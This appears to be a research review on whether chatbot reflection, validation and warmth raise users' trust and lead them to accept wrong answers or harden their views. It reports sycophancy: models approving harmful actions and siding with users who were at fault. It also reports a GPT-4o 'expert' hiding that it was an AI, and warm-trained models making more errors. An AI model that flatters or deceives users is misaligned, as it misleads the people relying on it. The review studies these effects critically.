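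This is good evidence that people don't want a chatbot to ignore them, because the alternative to reflective listening was "no user reference". It is weaker evidence about reflections themselves, because Angermayr and colleagues did not define the term for participants, and nobody had to talk to either chatbot. Accuracy of advice was not one of the six features, so the choices can't show whether people would accept less accurate advice in exchange for better listening.

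### Validating anger at work

The experiment most similar to the quarrel with Dana comes from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih had 1,208 employed Americans describe a recent incident at work that had made them angry, then discuss it over at least five exchanges with an "expert" in emotion regulation. The expert was always GPT-4o. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others saw a made-up LinkedIn profile for a consultant named Emily Carter, and the chatbot hid from them that it was an AI. In every group, it made a deliberate typo in about one in five replies.

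In every condition, the chatbot used cognitive reappraisal, which means changing how someone feels by changing how they interpret the situation. For example, it might suggest that a colleague has personal problems. In the validation conditions, it also named the person's emotion, affirmed it and claimed to share it, with sentences such as "It's hard not to feel it with you."

| What participants thought they were talking to | Style | People | How well it helped regulate anger (1–7) | Fall in anger (7-point scale) |
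|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal only | 283 | 3.44 | 0.92 |
| AI | With validation | 302 | 3.82 | 1.18 |
| Human | Reappraisal only | 316 | 4.03 | 1.24 |
| Human | With validation | 307 | 4.30 | 1.49 |

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation raised the perceived success of the conversation and made anger fall further. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Validation closed about two thirds of the gap in perceived success between the AI and the "human" that didn't validate. The comparison between the two AI groups is more trustworthy than those involving the "human" groups, because Li and Shih removed 87 people from the "human" groups who didn't believe they were talking to a human.

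Anger fell more even though the chatbot had told people that it shared their anger, which might surprise someone who fears that validation entrenches grievances. But Li and Shih didn't ask whether participants still blamed their colleague. A person can calm down and remain just as sure that they were wronged, or become even surer because an expert seems to agree.

The finding most relevant to trust is that validation led participants to rate the chatbot as more expert, experienced, knowledgeable, qualified and skilled. In a statistical analysis, this rise accounted for about 78% of validation's effect on perceived success. Both groups received the same kind of help from the same model, and a chatbot saying that it feels hurt too is not a sign of knowledge, so the participants' added confidence in it looks unwarranted.

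Two things weaken that reading. First, GPT-4o wrote a fresh reply each time, so its reappraisals may have differed between the groups, and nobody rated their quality. Second, the percentages don't single out expertise. When Li and Shih tested each possible explanation separately, perceived support accounted for 136% of the effect, empathy for 124% and attachment for 77%. These figures add up to far more than 100% because the ratings overlap, so participants may simply have liked the validating chatbot more and rated it higher on everything.

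The experiment also doesn't show whether people were right to accept the reappraisals. If the chatbot suggested that Dana was under pressure too, that would be a guess made without any information about her. The guess might be kind and useful, but if Dana regularly blames others for her own delays, the user's anger was justified, and losing it could be a mistake. Li and Shih note that anger can move people to confront unfair treatment.

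### Woebot, Therabot and the therapeutic alliance

Trials of therapy chatbots go back to at least 2017, when Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile tested Woebot, which delivered cognitive behavioral therapy to young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Angermayr and colleagues list Woebot among the chatbots that have measurably reduced such symptoms.

Dartmouth College's Therabot was the first generative AI chatbot tested in a clinical trial. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each participant to Therabot or a waitlist. Therabot users answered prompts about how they were feeling or started conversations themselves.

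Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users improved on average by 51% for depressive symptoms, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders, compared with before the trial. People on waitlists often improve somewhat too, so Therabot's own contribution was probably smaller, though Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that its users improved more than the waitlist group on all three. Because a waitlist offers neither exercises nor a sympathetic listener, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from feeling heard.

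Users also reported that they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). This is roughly what therapeutic alliance questionnaires measure when they ask about the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. The trial assigned nobody to a human therapist, so the comparison must rest on people outside the trial or on users' own impressions.

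An alliance helps treatment because the client has to do most of the work. Someone with an anxiety disorder may have to face a feared situation repeatedly, and will be more willing to try if they like and trust the program that suggests it. But if the same person asks whether it's safe to stop taking a medication, feeling understood doesn't make the answer more accurate, and it makes them more likely to follow a wrong answer and be harmed.

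Trust in a therapy chatbot can be partly warranted. A user who feels better after several weeks of exercises has some evidence that the exercises help, even if some of the improvement would have come anyway. Feeling understood on the first evening doesn't provide that evidence, and neither experience shows much about whether the chatbot's information about medication is accurate.

Alliance ratings are an especially poor guide for choosing between chatbots, because a user could feel the same bond with one trained for therapy as with one that wasn't. Dartmouth trained Therabot on conversations based on established therapeutic practice. Heinz and colleagues wrote that existing companion chatbots "can be highly engaging" but haven't been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms. The Dartmouth researchers also warned that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a crisis if clinicians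 don't oversee it.

Neither the Woebot trial nor the Therabot trial measured how accurate users' trust was. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, note that the Woebot trial reported outcomes and usage, and that the Therabot team monitored conversations for safety but did not analyze them systematically.

### MIBot, with and without reflections

Research on a chatbot for smokers comes closest to isolating the effect of reflections. Researchers in Toronto built MIBot to use motivational interviewing with people who were ambivalent about quitting. *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which the bot asks what the person likes most about smoking, reflects that they enjoy it because it helps them cope with stress, and then asks what they like least.

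*A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* tested four successive versions on separate groups, with 349 smokers in all. The first version only asked questions. The second also reflected the answers, the third did so with an improved generator, and the fourth added longer exchanges on some questions. Comparing the first two versions nearly isolates the effect of reflection, but the team developed the versions over time, so any difference could also come from who signed up for each test. The smokers rated their readiness to quit, their confidence that they could quit and how important quitting was to them. They were not asked whether they believed what the bot told them, so even a perfect comparison would not test the third step of the argument.

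Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) replaced the partly scripted program with one in which GPT-4o generated the whole conversation (*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*). A week after talking to it, 106 smokers rated their confidence that they could quit an average of 1.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* reported that an older, fully scripted chatbot had raised confidence by 0.8 points among 97 people.

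Ali and colleagues had no control group, so they cannot show that better listening caused the difference. They also mostly selected people who started with low confidence. Some of these people will have signed up on an unusually discouraged day and would have given a higher number a week later without any conversation. Nobody can say how much of the 1.7 points this explains.

In an automated assessment, 98% of the chatbot's statements met the standards of motivational interviewing, a higher share than for human counselors. But smokers rated it as less empathetic than human counselors are typically rated. Following the technique more closely evidently doesn't guarantee that a listener will seem more understanding, which fits the finding from human therapy that the number of reflections does not predict how well clients do.

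The belief that MIBot strengthened is also unusual because holding it may help make it true. A smoker who becomes more confident of quitting may try harder and so become more likely to succeed. Ali and colleagues chose confidence as their main measure because earlier research had found that it predicts quitting. The rise in confidence could thus be partly justified by its own effects, even if the smoker had no new evidence at the start. Most beliefs that people bring to an assistant, such as the belief that Dana sent her figures late, don't become more likely to be true when people grow surer of them.

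### The career-reflection trial

A trial by Serena Soh and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on how a reflecting chatbot affects people's commitment to their own plans. Over four days, young adults chose a career goal, found an obstacle and a way around it, planned three steps, and imagined their future. Half did this by talking with a GPT-4o agent, and the others wrote answers to nearly the same questions in an online journal. The first study had 165 students. The second recruited 277 people from across the United States, and 224 of them finished.

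Daily surveys showed benefits in both formats. But at the end of the larger study, people who had talked to the agent scored slightly lower than the journalers on committing to a career (β = −.07), identifying with their commitments (−.07) and exploring their choice in depth (−.08). They also had slightly more career doubt (.04) and a slightly weaker sense that their lives had purpose and meaning (−.08). These are standardized coefficients, where 0 means no difference, so the effects are small. Agent users were also more flexible about careers (.06), though, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options (.13).

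Taken at face value, this contradicts the suspicion that reflective chatbots make people more sure of themselves. But the researchers could not tell whether becoming less committed was a mistake, because there is no correct answer to check a career choice against. For example, a 25-year-old who becomes less sure of a poor plan has become better calibrated.

Nepal and colleagues then coded all 17,930 messages from the conversations with 185 people. They used language models that they had first checked against two human coders. The table compares some of the instructions given to the agent in the larger study with what it did.

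| Instruction | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Summarize occasionally | Restated or synthesized in 84% of replies |
| Do not "automatically validate everything the user says" | Validated in 51.7% of replies |
| Ask "gently challenging" questions | Challenged in 1.2% of replies |

"Validation" in this coding scheme covers praise, approval and reassurance, including agreement such as "That's a solid plan" and brief openers such as "Great". These openers made up about 40% of the validation in the hand-coded sample, so the agent gave substantial praise or reassurance in roughly a third of its replies. With the openers included, it validated users 48% to 57% of the time when they were exploring options, describing a hard day or typing a minimal answer, and 67% of the time after they committed to something, which is too indiscriminate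 for users to learn from its praise which of their plans are good.

#### Praise and decision demands

Nepal and colleagues found no reliable link between praise and any outcome. Praise was associated with more career doubt only until they accounted for the fact that people who were already doubtful had received more of it. They also tested, in 48 combinations, whether features of a day's conversation predicted how the person felt that evening, and found no evidence that they did.

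That result is reassuring only about large effects. The share of replies with praise ranged from 24% to 73%, so everyone received some, and the audit can't show what effect an agent that never praised would have had. Nepal and colleagues estimate that their day-by-day tests could have missed effects smaller than about .10, and most of the differences they were trying to explain between the agent and the journal were smaller than that.

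The audit is even less informative about reflection. The agent restated what people said in 84% of its replies, so researchers had little chance to see what happens when it doesn't. Nepal and colleagues point out that researchers can't determine the effect of something every conversation shared by counting behaviors.

One of the 32 tests on people's overall experience held up. The more often the agent asked someone to settle on a goal, obstacle, strategy or step, the more doubt that person reported at the end (β = .25, interval .14 to .36). The journal asked for each decision once, whereas the agent usually asked again if someone didn't choose. In one exchange, a participant asked to choose between seeking advice and applying broadly for jobs said they would combine the two. The agent said this made sense, then asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant guessed it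 would be seeking advice, maybe next week.

In 175 cases, participants responded to the agent's demand for a decision without making one. After the agent asked again, 55% of these exchanges ended in a commitment, but these commitments were worded more weakly than any other kind. Nearly half of all demands for a decision came with praise or approval in the same message. An agent that validates someone and then presses them can sound supportive and still leave them with a choice they don't fully endorse.

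The link between demands and doubt is observational, and indecisiveness alone would produce it. Indecisive people hesitate more, so the agent makes demands of them more often, and they would end up more doubtful even if the demands did no harm. Nepal and colleagues adjusted for how doubtful people were before the program, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the student study of 51 people, the link was weaker and not statistically significant (β = .10). Two predictions the team wrote down in advance also failed. People who faced more demands did not keep more career options open, and they did not report significantly more trouble with conflicting advice from others.

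Participants sounded surer during the conversations than they turned out to be later. On a five-point scale of how firmly they worded their plans, they averaged 4.11 at the start of a session and 4.32 at the end. In the surveys, however, they reported more doubt than the journalers did. A company that judged the agent only by its transcripts would have concluded that it made people more certain. People may word a plan firmly because they feel expected to reach a decision during the conversation, and only notice afterward that they aren't convinced.

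When the researchers asked agent users how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, about two thirds of the 106 who answered described no change. One wrote that "it's just reaffirmed things I already knew". Another felt "more confident and self affirmed on my desired career path" after thinking about it and discussing it. That confidence may have come from the praise or from four days of careful thought. Nepal and colleagues analyzed these answers only for people who had used the agent, so we can't tell whether the journalers felt as affirmed.

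## Whether reflections make people accept an assistant's answers

The trials of therapy and coaching chatbots did not test whether a reflection makes people more likely to take bad advice. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) came close, using questions about medication and only harmful advice.

### Harmful advice after a paraphrase

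Thirty-two adults each asked one question of each of four simulated voice assistants, which had different names and voices. Participants read the questions aloud from a script, and a research assistant pressed a button to play a recorded reply, which paraphrased the question and then gave advice. One question was whether Chinese ginseng root is safe for someone who takes Coumadin, a blood thinner. The good paraphrase restated this almost word for word. The garbled one began "You said you're calling to check in Cumberland" and later mentioned "traditional Chinese Jensen". After either paraphrase, the assistant said that ginseng is a common herbal supplement and can act as a stimulant in some people.

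Bickmore and colleagues took the questions and advice from an earlier study of Siri, Alexa and Google Home, in which clinicians had judged that acting on the advice could cause harm. The garbled paraphrases came from Siri's speech-recognition errors in that study.

Each person heard two good paraphrases and two garbled ones, and said after each reply what they would do.

| What participants said they would do | After a good paraphrase (64 trials) | After a garbled one (64 trials) |
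|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 33 (52%) | 21 (33%) |
| Look for more information | 17 (27%) | 26 (41%) |
| Contact a health professional, or do nothing | 14 (22%) | 17 (27%) |

People rated how well the assistant had understood the question at a median of 6.5 out of 7 after a good paraphrase and 4 after a garbled one. In interviews, several people linked this to trust. One said of the good paraphrase that "the trust comes right there", because the assistant had listened.

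Another participant's comment suggests how a paraphrase might do this. This person said that the assistant had understood "the full scope of the question" and had answered "by saying that it was safe to take". But the assistant didn't say this in either of its answers about safety. One was the ginseng answer above, and the other, for someone with a soy allergy, only explained what the active ingredient in Benadryl strips does. The participant seems to have inferred the reassurance, which is an easy mistake to make. If someone repeats back that you take a blood thinner and then calls ginseng a common supplement, you will probably assume that they would have mentioned any danger. So even a paraphrase without warmth can change what advice implies without changing the advice itself.

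Half of the replies also ended with a disclaimer that the information was not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor. In the experiment's clearest result, participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it. However, the paper doesn't report how many people followed the advice with and without the disclaimer, so some of the extra calls to doctors may have come from people who would otherwise have looked for more information. One participant found the advice more credible without the disclaimer, but another took it as a sign of a real company, which suggests that a disclaimer can sometimes add to an assistant's credibility.

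### The missing comparison

The experiment's main weakness is that every reply included a paraphrase. If half of the participants would have followed the advice without one, the good paraphrase had almost no effect and the garbled one put people off. If only a third would have followed it, the good paraphrase caused the whole difference. The suspicion that reflections make people accept answers requires the second explanation to be at least partly true. The first would be mostly good news, because people would be responding to real evidence that the assistant had misunderstood the question.

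Bickmore and colleagues emphasized the first explanation, concluding that paraphrases protect people by exposing misunderstandings. They recommended that assistants always paraphrase, but warned that an accurate paraphrase could lead people to trust bad advice. If an assistant rarely misunderstands its users, paraphrasing would give them little protection while still exposing them to most of that risk.

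People still followed the advice in a third of the replies that opened with a garbled paraphrase. In 47 trials, people rated the assistant's understanding below the midpoint of the scale, and in 11 of those they followed its advice anyway. People may have judged the assistant's understanding partly from its advice. For example, someone who asks about a headache and hears a list of painkillers can tell that the assistant roughly understood the question.

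The statistics are weaker than the abstract suggests. Bickmore and colleagues report χ² = 3.1 and P = .04 for the effect of the paraphrase on following the advice. A standard two-sided test would give a P of about .08 for that χ². The published P fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The researchers had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but they don't mention using one. A simple test on the raw counts gives a χ² of about 4.6 and a two-sided P of about .03, but it treats 128 answers from 32 people as if they came from 128 people. On the same generous assumption, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 36 percentage points.

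The paper's result for looking up more information contains an error. It gives χ² = 13.26 with P = .04, but a χ² that large would mean a P below .001. The raw counts give a χ² of about 2.8 and a P of about .09.

The result also may not carry over to today's assistants. Participants read out questions about allergies and prescriptions that mostly weren't their own, and nobody took any medicine based on the answers. The assistants predate language models, which seldom mistake the blood thinner "Coumadin" for "Cumberland". A modern assistant that misread the question would be more likely to produce a fluent paraphrase that left out the drug, and people may find an omission much harder to notice than nonsense. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a language model and a group that gets no paraphrase.

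### Clarifying questions and planted mistakes

The closest modern experiment used clarifying questions instead of paraphrases. Both are forms of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to go on. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation, with a written brief listing three firm requirements for each decision. Half got the assistant's answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

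One of the three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, an answer might propose a two-week timeline when the brief required installation within a week. Participants could catch these mistakes by comparing the answer with the brief, which stayed on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
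| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (0–100) | 61 | 68 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions also felt the assistant was better aligned with what they wanted, but their ratings of general trust did not change.

In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group averages, was practically the same without questions (0.56) and with them (0.66). The criterion fell from 0.00 to −0.38, so people were more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, when there were questions.

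Part of that shift was reasonable. The assistant fitted its answers to the preferences people had just stated, while the group without questions got options that the researchers had picked at random. Someone who wants to install their own lock has a good reason to reject an answer that includes an installer. The better fit can also explain some of the extra wrong answers people accepted, because a person who likes everything else about an answer has less reason to reread it. Their reviews may have been shorter because they had already thought about some of the options. A cleaner experiment would survey everyone's preferences beforehand, fit every answer to them, and have the assistant ask questions of only half the participants.

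Zheng and colleagues also varied where the mistake was. People accepted 60% of the wrong answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in a part that the assistant hadn't asked about. They also named the mistake less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23% against 37%). It looks as though people who have just told an assistant how they want a lock installed check the installation paragraph less closely, even though an assistant can understand their preference and still recommend something that misses the deadline. The same problem of fit applies here, because only the parts covered by a question reliably matched what the person wanted.

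Participants who said afterward that they had suspected a problem but hadn't identified it accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Those who had noticed the specific mistake accepted the paragraph 24% of the time. So if feeling understood makes people stop reading a little sooner, it can matter a good deal, because they may stop before they identify what is wrong.

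### Warm and empathetic styles

Researchers have run more experiments on tone, but they have mostly asked people how much they trust the assistant. The next four experiments can't show whether people trusted the assistant too much, because none of them deliberately included wrong answers.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people each complete 18 short interactions with Gemini 2.0. For half of the participants, the researchers used instructions to vary the model's warmth and competence. For the other half, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

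In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a University of Washington thesis, Su had 227 people read a conversation in which a woman called Anna asked a chatbot for advice about a security alert or about face masks. The supportive version opened by acknowledging that she might feel uneasy or concerned, while the precise version went straight to the steps.

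Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people describe a habit and an upsetting situation to a chatbot. Before its suggestion appeared, some saw a five-second display of "thinking" about emotional support, some saw "thinking" about expertise, and the rest saw none. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions using the same prompt in every group.

*The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI* (Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 277 people imagined a dispute with a landlord and used a rule-based legal chatbot. The empathetic and plain versions of the chatbot used the same legal logic. The empathetic one said "we" and "you", thanked people for their answers, and used phrases such as "Let us think this through".

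| Experiment | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | Stated trust, 7-point scale, highest against lowest level | Competence +2.3; warmth +0.6; cognitive empathy +0.5; affective empathy, none detected |
| Su | Two kinds of stated trust, 7-point scales, supportive against precise | Trust in the chatbot's care +0.36; trust in its competence −0.26 (could be chance) |
| Cox and colleagues | Warmth, 7-point scale, against no "thinking" | Emotional "thinking" +0.7; expertise "thinking" +0.2 (could be chance) |
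| Cox and colleagues | "Understanding and trust", 0–100, against no "thinking" | Emotional "thinking" +4 (could be chance); expertise "thinking" +10 |
| Brunswicker and colleagues | Stated trust, four 7-point items added together, empathetic against plain | +2.0 for people who weren't made angry; −0.5 for people who were |

Apparent competence had by far the largest effect on trust, but the result for empathy is more relevant to reflections. A reflection mainly displays cognitive empathy, so this result suggests that "You took the blame for a delay that you trace to Dana's figures" might raise trust, while "I feel hurt for you" might not. Cognitive empathy also made the replies seem more useful, by 0.9 points, and they may have been more useful. A model told to work out what the user thinks will probably write a better-targeted answer, and nobody held the content of the answers fixed or rated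 their quality. Some of the added trust could therefore be warranted. The difference between the two kinds of empathy may also not hold everywhere, since the angry workers in Li and Shih's study rated a chatbot as more expert when it validated their feelings and claimed to share them.

Su also asked people how likely they would be to follow the advice in Anna's place, which measures intention rather than reliance. Each extra point of trust in the chatbot's competence went with 0.63 points more willingness, while an extra point of trust in its care went with only 0.08, which could easily be chance. Trust in its care predicted willingness only when the stakes were low. If that pattern is causal, a supportive opening mostly raises the kind of trust that matters least for following risky advice. However, the supportive reply was much longer, and it asked Anna questions before giving her steps.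 Readers also rated the two versions as almost equally supportive (5.69 against 5.36), and they were watching the chatbot respond to someone else, so none of them could feel heard.

In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the "thinking" about expertise increased confidence in a way that looks clearly unjustified. The chatbot promised expert guidance and evidence-based strategies, but it generated its suggestions in the same way for people who saw no such promise. In the emotional "thinking", the chatbot often named the user's feelings, so this version was closer to a reflection. It made the chatbot seem warmer but didn't detectably raise the score for understanding and trust. However, only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. In written comments, some people said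 the warmth made them more willing to accept the suggestion, while others called it patronizing or fake.

Warm wording can fail with angry people, as it appeared to in the legal chatbot study. Participants who had read an infuriating version of the landlord story gave the highest trust ratings to a plain page of frequently asked questions. But the paper is inconsistent about which groups used the empathetic chatbot and which read the infuriating story, so the direction of its results is less certain.

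Studies of robots add little to this evidence. Tran and colleagues measured stated trust in their listening robot, but the robot gave no advice for people to accept or reject.

### Tone when people have to choose

*The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, is more informative because it varied the chatbot's tone, included wrong answers, and let participants choose whether to check them. 199 people answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and three of the six answers were wrong. The warm chatbot's answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants earned a small bonus for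 accuracy and could search the web using a button on the page. They also installed a browser extension that recorded which sites they visited.

When the chatbots were wrong, people still agreed with the warm one more often than the neutral one. The difference in tone wasn't very large. Participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.7 out of 7 and the neutral one's at 4.8. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots. Some checked every answer and others checked none. The extra agreement was unsupported, because praise like "Amazing question!" isn't evidence that the answer is right. Paraphrasing what the user said might not have the same effect as praise.

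Two other experiments found that attitudes can change without a matching change in decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but gave similar amounts to charity with either. People who got no advice also gave similar amounts, so the advice had little effect on donations, and extra trust in the adviser had little chance to matter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant's warmth and its references to the user's background changed how confident people were in a group of experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that decisions changed without a change in trust.

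In all three experiments that gave people wrong answers, people accepted those answers more when the assistant had shown understanding or warmth. But the conditions in each experiment differed in something other than an accurate reflection. One used a garbled paraphrase as the comparison, another had answers that fitted people's preferences better, and the third had a chatbot that praised the question. The third step of the argument is plausible for belief in an assistant's answers, but nobody has yet shown that an accurate paraphrase or a validating sentence is enough by itself to make people accept an answer more.

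### Accuracy in models trained to be warm

All of these experiments tried to keep the quality of the answers separate from their tone. In a real assistant the two may be connected, because training a model to sound warmer can also change the content of its answers. This matters for the fourth step of the argument, that nothing about accuracy justifies the rise in confidence. If warmer models are less accurate, users who notice the warmth should become slightly less confident.

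Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*) on five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with expressions of empathy, validating language, informal wording and words such as "we". They told it to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy, then trained the five models on the rewritten replies.

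The trained models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The error rates also depended on what the user added to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
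| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |

The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. But even 7.4 points is a lot for models whose original error rates ran from 4% to 35%. The larger gap when users express sadness is especially concerning, because people who say they are sad are the most likely to get a reflection and perhaps the most inclined to welcome it.

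Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the gap only slightly, to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers also trained some models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. They ran this check on only two models for the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and added GPT-4o for the *Nature* version. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, also tended to increase errors, but by less and not as consistently.

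Surprisingly, models became less accurate after training on replies that were supposed to keep their factual content. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human writing often goes with softening the truth or avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns to be warm may also learn these habits.

Suppose that an original model is wrong 20% of the time and its warm version 27%, and that a user is equally likely to be talking to either. Before reading a reply, the user should expect it to be right 76.5% of the time. If the reply is noticeably warm, that should fall to about 73%. The drop is small, but Li and Shih's participants adjusted in the opposite direction when they took validation as a sign of expertise.

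This doesn't make every reflection a warning sign. The training changed several features of style at once, and nobody has trained a model only to paraphrase accurately and then measured its errors. The five models are well behind current ones, and developers can train for warmth and accuracy at the same time. The *DelusionEval* results also suggest a model can reflect often without agreeing with errors.

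No users took part in the *Nature* study, so it can't show how many of the extra mistakes people would have accepted. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, users accepted 39% of wrong answers without clarifying questions and 52% after them. At those rates, if an assistant is wrong 20% of the time, users accept about 8 mistakes in every 100 answers without the questions and about 10 after them. If the assistant's error rate also rises to 27%, they accept about 14 after the questions. These rates come from experiments on different things, so the total is only an illustration. But a company that tested its model's accuracy and its users' judgment separately would see two fairly modest changes, and could easily overlook that its users were accepting nearly twice as many mistakes.

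## Whether validation makes people surer of their own views

The user who asked about emailing the team already has an opinion about Dana. A warm reply could harden that opinion, or it could only make the user like the assistant more. Researchers have mostly studied this by having chatbots side with people in quarrels, and those people end up surer of their views than people whose chatbots criticized them. But nearly all of these chatbots were supportive and also agreed with the user, so the results are mainly about agreement.

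### Siding with users in quarrels

The best-known work is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

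On the general requests, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models' approval rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. Readers had judged the writer at fault in all of the chosen forum posts, so the human approval rate there was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those posts. They also approved of 47% of the harmful actions.

For the general requests and the harmful actions, these rates leave out every reply that didn't openly approve or disapprove. A typical model did either in only 885 of its replies to the 3,027 requests, so open approval appeared in roughly a quarter of all its replies. For the forum posts, the models had to answer with only a verdict on who was at fault, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) in the preprint of the same title. Such a verdict contains no validation, so the 51% measures only agreement.

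The team then ran three experiments on people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts whose writers were blamed by readers, then read a reply that said they were either right or wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored when the reply took their side.

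| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right (1–7) | Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | Trust in the model's ability (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Among those who had read that they were wrong, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read that they were right.

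To separate tone from content, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", without changing what the reply said about the conflict. The friendly tone had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to make amends. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but had no detectable effect on their judgment of themselves.

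The experiments had no neutral reply, and nobody rated themselves before reading a reply, so the results would look the same if approval had no effect and criticism alone lowered the ratings. The published percentages imply average self-ratings of about 5.3 after an approving reply and 3.3 after a disapproving one in the first experiment, and about 5.2 and 4.2 in the live chat. The effect was twice as large in the first experiment almost entirely because ratings after disapproval were lower there.

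### Agreement compared with a neutral reply or none

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng, compared versions of GPT-4o that had identical instructions on tone. One version agreed with users and supported their views, another presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a third questioned users' reasoning.

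In the longest of their studies, 1,364 people used one of these chatbots or none for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week about situations in which support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic version made people feel more understood and more inclined to act on its advice. They were more certain of their own perspective than people who used the challenging version, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. Their intellectual humility was almost the same as the neutral group's (d = 0.01). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more than those who used the neutral version, and were no less willing to take that person's perspective.

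In one study of 391 people, by contrast, participants rated the sycophantic version higher for giving them confidence and clarity about their next steps (d = 0.39). This is closer to confidence in a plan than to confidence about who was at fault.

I would expect from these results that much of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from criticism lowering people's confidence.

Alternatively, the neutral replies may have raised people's certainty too. Cheng and colleagues found in their own tests that people often took a neutral reply as approval, and an assistant that discusses how to word the email to the team does seem to accept that the email should be sent. Comparing against the group without a chatbot can't settle this, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured certainty after each conversation and so have no measurements for that group.

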